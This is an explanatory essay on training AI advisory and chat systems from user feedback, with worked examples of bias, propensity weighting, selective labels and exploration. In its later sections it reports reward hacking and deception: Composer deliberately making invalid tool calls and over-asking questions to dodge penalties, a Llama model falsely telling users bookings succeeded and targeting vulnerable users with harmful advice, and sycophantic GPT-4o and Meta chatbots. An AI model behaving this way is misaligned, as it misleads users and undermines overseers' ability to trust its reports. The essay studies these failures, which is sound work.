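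The attention an operator gives to a single recommendation creates a similar problem. In the model of search clicks, people examine every result they click, but a clinician can accept advice without reading it. Suppose a system gives 200 recommendations in complex cases, 30% of them wrong, and 800 in routine cases, 5% of them wrong. Clinicians look closely at 80% of the complex cases and 10% of the routine ones. They override any advice they find to be wrong and accept the rest.

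They therefore override 48 complex recommendations and 4 routine ones, or 5.2% of the total. If the developer studies only the 240 cases in which the clinicians looked closely, the advice seems to be wrong 21.7% of the time. The true figure is 10%, and weighting by attention recovers it:

(48 / 0.8 + 4 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 100 / 1,000 = 10%

Logs don't record how much attention clinicians paid. Response time is a rough substitute, and correcting for attention fails if clinicians pay closer attention because of something about the patient that isn't in the record.

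### Combining weights with predictions

The developer can also train a model to predict the missing responses. Predictions avoid the noise of large weights, but they are biased wherever the model is wrong. Doubly robust estimation starts with a prediction for every case and uses the weighted responses to correct the total:

(1/*N*) × [sum over all cases of prediction + sum over shown cases of (response − prediction) / propensity]

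In the earlier example of 1,000 easy and hard cases, the model might predict acceptance rates of 75% and 40% when the true rates are 80% and 30%. Its predictions then add up to 680 acceptances. In the 720 easy cases with advice, the model predicts 540 acceptances and operators accepted 576 times, so the correction is 36/0.9 = 40. In the 20 hard cases with advice, the model predicts 8 acceptances and operators accepted 6 times, so the correction is −2/0.1 = −20. The corrected total is 680 + 40 − 20 = 700, so the estimate is again 70%.

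The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the propensities are right. If the predictions are right on average for each kind of case, the corrections cancel out even when the propensities are wrong. If the propensities are right, the corrections make up for any errors in the predictions. If both are wrong, as with the faulty predictions above and a propensity of 0.5 for hard cases instead of 0.1, the estimate would be 71.6%. That is still better than the raw 78.6%, but it could equally have been worse.

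Schnabel and colleagues suggested doubly robust estimation as a next step for recommender systems, and others took it up. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (2024) cites one version that trains the predictions and the correction together and another described as "conservative". Caution is sensible because the correction still divides by the propensity, so a poor prediction in a rarely shown case can badly distort the estimate. Like plain weighting, doubly robust estimation also cannot adjust for a reason that nobody recorded.

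### Outcomes that depend on the decision

Unrecorded reasons become a serious problem when a person's decision determines which outcome we observe. The table shows invented figures for 600 patients with mild heart failure and 400 with severe heart failure. Each patient's clinician either accepted the drug recommendation or referred the patient.

| Decision | Mild patients (admitted) | Severe patients (admitted) | Raw admission rate | Weighted admission rate |
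|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 480 (24) | 80 (16) | 7.1% | 11.0% |
| Referral | 120 (12) | 320 (80) | 20.9% | 16.0% |

Patients given the drug had almost 14 fewer admissions per 100 than those referred, mostly because clinicians referred the sicker patients. Weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of the decision they received reduces the difference to 5 per 100. For patients given the drug, that probability is 0.8 if their illness was mild and 0.2 if it was severe. If the record doesn't include severity, every patient appears to have had the same 56% chance of getting the drug, and weighting leaves the raw difference unchanged. Singh and colleagues list propensity weighting among the methods that their check against patient outcomes requires, but they don't develop it.

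Sometimes one of the decisions reveals no outcome. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned to court, and a doctor who orders no test gets no diagnosis. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this *The Selective Labels Problem*. It also occurs in hiring, lending, child welfare and social media moderation, according to *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024). In the medical example, a model trained on the known outcomes estimates how likely disease is among patients a doctor thought worth testing, a narrower group than the developer intended.

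Treating untested patients as healthy can make matters worse. Suppose 10% of people in each of two groups are ill, and doctors test 80% of the ill people in one group and 40% in the other. The log shows illness rates of 8% and 4%, and a model would learn that the second group is healthier. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* warns that observational data alone can't show whether such a difference is real, and that finding out may take a carefully planned experiment.

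### Learning from differences between decision-makers

Decision-makers who disagree provide some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, and the most lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants while a stricter judge releases 80. Lakkaraju and colleagues' contraction method starts with the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and removes the ten that the algorithm rates riskiest. It then compares misconduct among the remaining 80 with misconduct among the 80 whom the stricter judge released.

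Contraction allows for judges who know things the record lacks, because it compares real outcomes without modeling the judges' reasons. Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency similarly in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), as did Angelova and colleagues in their study of bail overrides.

However, this comparison somewhat favors the algorithm. It leaves out the ten defendants whom the lenient judge detained, so the algorithm benefits from whatever that judge noticed about them. If the algorithm would have released five of the ten, contraction could understate its failures by up to five per 100 defendants. The problem shrinks as the most lenient judge releases more people. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and develops the idea more formally. It treats the assigned decision-maker as an instrument,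 meaning something that influences the decision but has no other connection to the outcome.

Both approaches work only if different decision-makers receive similar cases. This is a reasonable assumption for many courts and perhaps for an emergency department that allocates patients by shift. It is doubtful in primary care, where the physician a patient sees probably depends on location, insurance and work schedules, as De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*.

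### Learning from agreement between experts

Disagreement can't help where all the experts decide the same way. In New Hampshire, for example, a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, so the propensity of seeing the outcome can be zero. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such zeros are normal under selective labels, because experts are most consistent about the cases they find easiest. They propose to treat the experts' shared judgement as the missing label:

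1. Train a model to predict the experts' decisions, which the log records for every case.
2. Where the predicted chance of the decision that reveals the outcome is below a cut-off, such as 5%, add the case to the training data with the experts' judgement as its label.
3. Weight the cases with known outcomes by their propensities, to correct the remaining imbalance.

The researchers tested this on records from the Allegheny County child welfare hotline, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The outcome was whether the child had to leave home within two years of the call, which the researchers knew only if a worker chose to investigate. Adding the experts' labels made little difference to overall performance, because workers confidently dismissed few calls.

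The researchers then altered the labels so that workers confidently and correctly dismissed many more calls. A model trained only on known outcomes did badly on the dismissed calls, and nobody could have detected this from the known outcomes alone. Because the researchers built the altered data to make the experts right, the test shows that the method works when its assumption is true, but not how often that is.

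Usually only one expert sees each case, which makes consistency hard to measure. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) estimate how strongly each expert's past decisions influence the model's prediction. If many experts' decisions influence it, those experts probably agree, but if only one or two people's do, the prediction may only reproduce their habits. On the hotline data, the method helped the model identify families whom workers considered high-risk even though the child never had to leave home.

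De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that experts may agree because they share a mistake or a prejudice, and that the data alone can't rule this out. If nearly every clinician at a clinic refers heart failure patients because none has started a patient on the drug before, the method would treat referral as the right answer and produce the suppression bias that Singh and colleagues want to prevent.

A more cautious developer can report a range. Suppose doctors test 300 of 1,000 patients and 60 test positive. Depending on the 700 untested patients, between 6% and 76% of all patients have the disease. If the developer assumes that untested patients are no more likely to be ill than tested ones, the upper limit falls to 20%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise gives only bounds when decision-makers may have acted on unrecorded information.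 It gives a single estimate only under the assumptions that selection depends on recorded information and that each kind of case had a real chance of selection.

| Method | Can experts act on unrecorded information? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity weighting | No, if that information also predicts the response or outcome | A propensity above zero in every kind of case |
| Doubly robust estimation | No, for the same reason | A propensity above zero, and either good propensities or good predictions |
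| Contraction and instruments | Yes | Similar cases for each decision-maker, and differences in leniency |
| Expert consistency | Only where the experts agree | Experts who are right when they agree |
| Bounds | Yes | A willingness to accept a wide range |

None of these methods corrects an outcome that the advice has changed, such as a diagnosis a doctor entered because the system suggested it.

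### Advice that disappears for good

An advisory system can learn only from responses to the recommendations it shows. Suppose it tries each new recommendation ten times and drops any that operators accept fewer than five times. A recommendation that operators would accept 60% of the time in the long run has a 17% chance of failing this trial through bad luck. The system then stops showing it and gets no more responses that could correct the estimate. A recommendation with a long-run acceptance rate of 40% has the same 17% chance of being accepted six or more times in its trial, but the system keeps showing it, so later responses reveal the mistake. The system is therefore much more likely to correct an estimate that is too high than one that is too low.

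Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem. They imagine an organisation that has trained its clinicians to refer few patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override the system's referral advice, so retraining lowers the score for that advice and the system gives it less often. Some patients who need a cardiologist then go without one. When they get worse, the record shows only that their heart failure progressed, and nothing connects this to the missing advice. Meanwhile, the override rate is low, the reward model is internally consistent and the capability estimates have settled. A manager looking at these measures would conclude the system was working well.

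*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the resulting error can be as large as the model allows. To put its example in terms of loans, suppose that 90% of applicants are type A, 10% are type B, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, which raises type B's score and lowers type A's by the same amount. With full information, the best setting is zero, which treats both types alike.

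If the number starts even slightly above zero, the lender approves only type B. These borrowers all repay, so retraining raises the number to its maximum, and the lender grows more confident in a rule that excludes 90% of good customers. The model is unrealistically rigid, but the applicants' behaviour never changes in the example, so the error comes entirely from learning only about approved applicants.

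Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to keep the rejected applicants in the training data. For each of them, the developer specifies a range for the probability of repayment, and training guards against the worst case within it. For a standard type of model, the possible error in one round of retraining is then at most proportional to

share of cases without labels × average width of the range

If 20% of cases have no label, narrowing the range from 0–100% to 30 percentage points cuts this limit by 70%. In a lending simulation, the method did almost as well as training with every label. The guarantee depends on the range containing the true probability, and a developer who is wrongly sure that a group will not repay can still exclude it.

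### Showing advice at random

The direct remedy is exploration, deliberately showing some advice that the system would normally hide. Showing even a small random share gives every case a propensity above zero, and the developer knows that propensity exactly. If a clinic network has 5,000 cases a year in which the system no longer recommends the SGLT2 inhibitor, showing the recommendation in a random 4% of them would produce 200 responses, each with a weight of 25. Those responses would be enough to estimate the acceptance rate to within about seven percentage points.

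Finding out whether patients benefit takes much longer. Detecting the drug's effect on hospital admissions requires about 1,800 patients per group, which would take the clinics at least nine years at 200 patients a year.

The main drawback of exploration in a search engine or coding assistant is a slightly worse product. Joachims and colleagues note that randomising results lowers their quality, so they limit their swaps to a small share of searches. In medicine the objections are more serious. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that high stakes make careful evaluation essential, but also make it hard to try an unproven system where people currently trust only human judgement.

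Randomizing which recommendations appear could harm a patient if a tired doctor follows a poor one. Two patients with the same condition would get different treatment by chance, probably without their consent. Extra recommendations also distract from the ones that matter, and a few strange ones could make clinicians distrust the rest.

Because the clinician still makes the decision, randomising advice is a milder intervention than randomising treatment, but only to the extent that clinicians check the advice. In Goddard's experiment, advice sometimes led general practitioners to abandon a right prescription for a wrong one. A better argument for exploration is that a system with a fixed cut-off already treats similar patients differently, depending on which side of the cut-off they fall, and learns nothing from it. Precedents for varying advice in high-stakes settings include the alternate-week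 test of the New York vaccine filter and the randomised trial of a pretrial risk assessment that Imai and Jiang analysed.

Whether exploration is acceptable depends largely on what the developer randomises. Showing a guideline-supported recommendation that the system would normally hide adds little risk beyond that of ordinary good practice, provided the patient has no recorded reason to avoid the drug. Withholding a warning about a lethal drug interaction to gather data would be indefensible. Between these extremes, the developer could limit exploration to cases near the cut-off, where the grounds for hiding the advice are weakest, and have clinicians approve the list of eligible recommendations beforehand.

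Singh and colleagues suggest three checks that need no randomisation: tracking which recommendations the system has stopped making, comparing its advice with guidelines, and periodically testing low-scoring recommendations on cases set aside for validation. These checks could reveal that the system had stopped recommending referrals to cardiology, but they wouldn't show how today's clinicians would respond if it started again. To learn that, a clinic would still have to show clinicians the missing recommendation.

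## When the system learns what is accepted instead of what is correct

Training a model for acceptance makes it more likely to give whatever advice operators accept. That includes correct advice, but also advice that is cautious, short, familiar or flattering, or whose mistakes are hard to find. Unlike a display filter, this training changes the advice itself.

Suppose a hospital system can recommend a dose in two ways. It can calculate the dose from the patient's weight and kidney function, which often gives an unfamiliar number, or it can repeat the dose the clinic usually prescribes. The table gives invented figures for 100 patients.

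| | Calculated dose | Usual dose |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 60 |
| Correct and accepted | 54 | 48 |
| Wrong and accepted | 1 | 28 |
| Accepted in total | 55 | 76 |

Clinicians accept 60% of the correct calculated doses but only 10% of the wrong ones, because they check unusual numbers. They accept 80% of the correct usual doses and 70% of the wrong ones, because familiar numbers don't stand out. Under the simplified reward for Cursor's completion model (0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection), the average reward is 0.30 for the calculated dose and 0.51 for the usual dose.

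If the system starts by giving each kind of advice half the time, it is right for 75% of patients, and clinicians accept 65.5% of its advice. Training then makes it recommend the usual dose more often. Acceptance rises towards 76% while accuracy falls towards 60%, so a developer who tracks only the acceptance rate would think the system is steadily improving.

The same reward would favour the better advice if clinicians checked both kinds equally well. If they accepted 60% of correct doses and 10% of wrong ones whichever way the system chose the dose, they would accept the calculated dose 55% of the time and the usual dose 40%. So acceptance works as a proxy if operators spot mistakes about equally well in every kind of advice the model could give. Otherwise, training favours the kind whose mistakes they miss. Mozannar and colleagues cite Goodhart's law here, the principle that a measure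 stops being useful once people make it a target.

### Short suggestions and complete ones

Mozannar and colleagues were concerned that a model rewarded for each acceptance would favor short suggestions. If each line of a seven-line suggestion has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants, independently of the others, the chance that all seven are right is only 48%. The model therefore gets more reward by offering one line at a time, even though the programmer then has to check and accept seven suggestions.

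To test this, Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance from the code and the suggestion alone, and it reached an AUC of 0.70. They then took 164 Python problems with known solutions, which had a median length of seven lines. For each problem, they created candidate suggestions by cutting off the correct solution after each token (a word, symbol or part of a word), with the complete solution as the last candidate. Every candidate was therefore correct up to the point where it stopped, and they wanted the model to choose the complete solution.

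When the model had only the problem description, the length of its highest-scoring candidate varied almost evenly from very short to complete. When it also had one to three lines of the solution, the highest-scoring candidate lay in the first fifth of the solution for over 60 of the 164 problems, compared with about 33 under an even spread. For at least 40 problems, the highest-scoring candidate was a single token.

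The researchers call this "some evidence" and give two caveats. The model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot showed, so its preference may partly reflect Copilot's tendency to show short ones, although maximising acceptance would not correct that tendency. The model also worked from embeddings (numerical summaries of the code), which may have biases that a fully retrained language model would not. In addition, no programmer saw the fragments, and fragments that stop mid-line are probably unlike most suggestions in the log, so their scores may be unreliable.

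A developer could reward the number of accepted lines instead of the number of acceptances. In the example above, a one-line suggestion would then average 0.9 accepted lines and a seven-line suggestion 3.3. The average would be highest, at about 3.5, for suggestions of nine or ten lines, but suggestions that long are completely right less than 40% of the time, so the programmer would have to read and reject most of them. A developer who rewards length therefore also needs to penalize rejections, and the balance between the reward and the penalty determines what the model learns to offer.

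### How Composer avoided negative rewards

Cursor has described how similar problems arose in Composer, its coding agent. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues explain that a simulation can reproduce the computer quite well, but not the person using it. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real sessions, in a cycle with four steps:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, and convert their responses into rewards.
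2. Adjust the model to earn more reward.
3. Run the new version through a set of tests to check that it hasn't become worse at anything important.
4. Release it to users.

The cycle takes only about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the version Cursor is updating. Data from older versions would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In live comparisons using Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both measures are better than acceptance alone because they depend on what the user did after seeing the result. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. Response delays also fell by 10.3%, and faster answers alone could have prevented some complaints.

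Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. One was to make an invalid tool call on tasks where it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues describe these calls as deliberate. Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A real attempt with a 20% chance of success then has an expected reward of −0.6, while an invalid call brings no penalty. An invalid call is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

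The other problem was that Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and code it didn't write could not earn a penalty. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often, and the share of responses that contained edits fell steeply. Cursor discovered this by monitoring the editing rate, then changed the reward function to stabilise it.

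In both cases, the model could avoid a likely penalty by doing something that carried none. Cursor deliberately uses the same incentive to teach its completion model when to show nothing. In a clinical system, the result could be vague advice. If rejected recommendations are penalised but "consider specialist input" is not, training will favour the vague phrase in difficult cases, where the clinician most needs a specific answer.

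### Faults that users do not notice

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well. Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes reward hacking a greater risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, earning more of it makes the model better by definition.

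The last point is true, but the question is whether the reward captures what users want. Cursor's own examples are also weak support for the idea that users catch cheating. Users may well have noticed the failures behind the broken tool calls, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the users' reactions had no effect on training. The company discovered the excess of questions through its own monitoring.

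Users can correct a fault only if they notice it in time and react in a way that affects the reward. Composer currently receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the program crashes at once, the user will probably complain within that hour. But if the edit creates a security hole that an attacker finds a year later, the unsafe code counts until then as an edit that the user kept.

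Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when users can't see its failures. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often told them that the booking had succeeded. At other times it acted as though it had not yet tried to book, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea.

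The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The checking model was worse at recognising this, and a real user might never realise anything had gone wrong.

A fault can also escape notice because it affects few people. Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to identify these users from details of their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Average satisfaction would hardly reveal the harmful advice.

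Standard tests did not reveal the harmful behaviour either, because the model's scores for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxic language were no different from before training. The researchers also added ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved the model's test scores, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was solved.

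Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to give feedback that a model could exploit. The study therefore shows what training can produce if some users give such feedback, but not how many real users do. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The largest model they tested, with 27 billion parameters, is also small by current standards.

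### Flattery

According to OpenAI, feedback from real users encouraged flattery in an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT then used. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

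OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An added signal can make a system favor flattering answers even when it has less weight than the main signal. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer leads by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.68.

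OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the results of those tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead because of their response. The company had therefore used users' approval both to help train the model and as evidence that the training had worked. Flattery raises approval, so a flattering model easily passes such a check. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users respond well.

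OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment. The update also included more recent data and changes to ChatGPT's memory, and the company doesn't separate their effects from those of the ratings in its account.

Meta's experiment better isolates the effect of user feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* compares three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted "Love" reactions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

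| | No weight | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason and repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version that wasn't. In its introduction, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes helpfulness as maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall.

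The gain in hearts was also small in absolute terms, from about 100 of every 100,000 replies before the change to 128 afterwards. The helpfulness score came from a model trained on paid annotators' judgements, so the loss of helpfulness may have affected far more replies than the extra hearts did.

Love reactions had looked like a good proxy beforehand. Users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predicted reactions correlated at 0.95 with the changes Meta observed in live tests. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to attract hearts, so the comparison did not reveal the problem with goodbyes.

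### Engagement and stated preference

Recommender systems have a similar problem with engagement, meaning clicks, replies, viewing time and other reactions a platform can count. Researchers often compare engagement with stated preferences, or what people say they want to see.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 users of Twitter (now X). For each user, they collected the top ten posts from the engagement-based ranking and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order. They liked posts from the engagement ranking slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they valued political posts from the engagement ranking 0.18 standard deviations less than the newest political posts from accounts they followed. The political posts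 from the engagement ranking also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so extra time is weak evidence that people valued what they saw.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Epstein, Bernstein and colleagues compared 715 X users' answers to a questionnaire about their values with the posts in their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the conflict appeared mainly in the posts users replied to. People often reply because they disagree. An algorithm that counts an angry reply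 as interest makes the same mistake as a clinical system that counts an override as an acceptance.

The study was observational, so it can't prove that replies caused the pattern. However, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest source of "ragebait". He said that giving this part 15 times as much weight for posts by friends had cut ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level.

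Ranking by stated values gives people a very different feed from ranking by engagement. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users set the importance of 19 values with sliders and reordered their feeds to match. The average Kendall's tau between the new order and the engagement order was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means identical orders, 0 means unrelated orders and −1 means exact opposites.

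*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes feeds that researchers built after interviewing people about what they wanted. Participants preferred the new feed only slightly more often than the standard one (40% vs. 38% of the time). The interviews mainly led to stronger opinions in both directions.

People can also sincerely prefer posts that confirm what they already believe. When Milli and colleagues ranked the same posts by users' own ratings, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer posts from the political side the user opposed. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 posts per user to choose from, so they couldn't test whether people would welcome more civil posts from their opponents.

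Measures of engagement and satisfaction can both miss effects on other people. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Most of the alternatives aimed to reduce hostility between supporters of different parties. Averaged over all five, the alternatives reduced it very slightly, by 0.03 standard deviations. Time on X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and time on Reddit by 0.2. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences overall. A developer looking only at time on X would have kept the new feeds, and one looking only at reported experience would have dropped them, but neither would have known that hostility had fallen.

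A feed can expose people to less toxic political content than an engagement ranking does without making their overall experience worse. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a redesigned ranking and a simple chronological feed both did this in an experiment on the social network Bluesky.

### Remedies and what they miss

One remedy is to reward advice only if the operator keeps it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 20% increase in accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. Counting characters prevents a one-word suggestion from scoring as high as a complete function, and counting only retained characters excludes code that programmers accept and then delete.

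If persistence is used as the label, a faulty edit still counts as correct until someone finds the fault. Suppose 20 of 100 accepted edits are faulty, and programmers remove five of these within an hour and another eight within a month. After an hour, 15 of the 95 remaining edits (16%) are faulty, and after a month, 7 of 87 (8%) are. Waiting a month would halve the share of wrong labels, but a company that released a new version every five hours could have released 144 by then. The data would describe a model that users no longer had, which Cursor's short cycle is meant to avoid. Programmers also rewrite good code when a project changes, and may leave bad code alone for years because nobody opens the file.

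Cursor expects some delay to arise naturally as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues predict that users will respond less often but more clearly, because they will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This should help with faults visible in the finished program, but it will also make it harder to tell which of the agent's many steps caused a bad result.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames the model's flattery on an update that relied too much on short-term feedback, and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction as a remedy. This would help if people tire of flattery or later regret the advice. But people may also keep returning to a chatbot because they have come to depend on it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* also notes that very long-term signals, such as whether users come back, can be much harder to predict from a model's replies.

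Training for long-term approval might make manipulation worse, because a model could learn to influence users over many conversations. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as these training methods improve. They tried conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns, but the training was too unstable to settle the question.

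Asking people directly avoids treating anger or habit as approval, but few people answer. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports very low participation in a live news recommender's weekly reader survey, even though the survey is short and has only one question for each thing it measures. The few who reply may differ from those who don't, which is also a problem with voluntary ratings. A platform also can't ask about every post.

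In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked about the feed as a whole by having 20 young adults design one for an imaginary person. The participants considered their feeds more satisfying than one designed for engagement, and their feeds also drew on more reliable sources. But the researchers recruited only people whose behaviour already differed from their stated preferences, and people may choose more responsibly for an imaginary reader than for themselves.

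A more basic limit of stated satisfaction in an advisory system is that people can be satisfied with wrong advice. A thumbs-up is a statement of satisfaction, and this kind of feedback helped produce the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. In the dosing example, clinicians could be sincerely satisfied with all 76 of the usual doses they accepted, including the 28 that were wrong.

Developers can also combine user feedback with other rewards, as Meta did, but simply adding them lets popularity make up for poor advice. Suppose helpfulness counts for 70% of the reward and predicted hearts for 30%. A useful reply that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.1 for hearts gets 0.45, while a cheerful goodbye that scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.9 for hearts gets 0.55. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests counting hearts only when a reply is already helpful enough. If the minimum helpfulness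 score were 0.5, the goodbye would get no credit for hearts and its total would fall to 0.28, below the useful reply's 0.45.

Meta left this idea for future work. A minimum helpfulness score would stop the model from becoming less helpful to earn more hearts, but only to the extent that bad answers receive low scores. If the annotators behind the score miss the same errors as users, a wrong answer can meet the minimum and still earn hearts. The developer therefore needs people who have not seen the system's advice to judge what is correct in some cases.

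## How operators' deference changes over time

Operators rarely check advice with the same care for long. They may tire during a shift, learn over months that the system is usually right, or lose the skill to spot its mistakes. Each of these makes an acceptance weaker evidence that the advice was right, and usually makes acceptances more common.

Suppose a system's advice is right 90% of the time, operators who check a wrong recommendation notice the error 80% of the time, and nobody rejects correct advice. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases.

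| Cases checked | Advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Errors overridden | Share of accepted advice that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 920 | 20 | 80 | 97.8% |
| Half | 960 | 60 | 40 | 93.8% |
| A fifth | 984 | 84 | 16 | 91.5% |
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% |

If operators go from checking every case to checking a fifth of them, acceptance rises from 92% to 98.4%, but the accepted advice is right less often. The log then contains a fifth as many corrections and more than four times as many errors marked as accepted.

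Before the operator responds, the odds that the advice is right are 9 to 1. An acceptance multiplies those odds by

1 / (1 − share of cases checked × share of errors caught when checking)

When operators check every case, the odds rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, to 45 to 1. When they check a fifth of cases, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.19, to less than 11 to 1.

The acceptance rate would also be 98.4% if operators checked every case and the advice were right 98% of the time, so a developer who sees acceptance rise from 92% to 98.4% can't tell from the rate alone whether the system has improved or its users check fewer cases. The developer also can't tell inattention from lack of skill, because operators who check three quarters of cases and catch 80% of the errors in them produce the same acceptance rate as operators who check every case and catch 60%.

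### Automation bias within a session

Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, can appear the first time someone uses a system. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studied it in 18 clinicians, 14 of them still at medical school. The clinicians had to mark every mention of a symptom, drug, procedure or other clinical concept in a set of medical notes and link each one to the right entry in a vocabulary of over 400,000.

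In the second stage of the study, the software had already marked some phrases and chosen an entry for each. Clinicians accepted over 99% of the fully correct suggestions. When the software had marked the right phrase but chosen the wrong entry, the median clinician accepted 17% of these suggestions unchanged. For example, ten clinicians accepted the entry "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, for a patient with a persistent cough.

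The suggestions also affected how clinicians handled text that the software had left unmarked. Clinicians with suggestions found a median of 58% of the harder phrases that the software had missed, compared with 74% for clinicians without suggestions. This comparison is rough because only three people worked without them. But only one of the clinicians who received suggestions did better with them than in their own earlier work without them. An interaction log would not show this loss, because a clinician who fails to add a phrase makes no override.

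The clinicians did not notice the change in themselves. They all said the suggestions made the remaining phrases easier to find. One reported double-checking for unmarked parts, although the share of harder phrases this clinician found had dropped from 63% to 37%.

Deference was also unrelated to skill. The clinician who accepted the most wrong entries (58%) had earlier been more accurate than their group's average, and the one who accepted the fewest (8%) had found fewer correct annotations than average. This is a problem for the capability weights that Singh and colleagues propose, because a highly skilled clinician may still accept advice without much thought.

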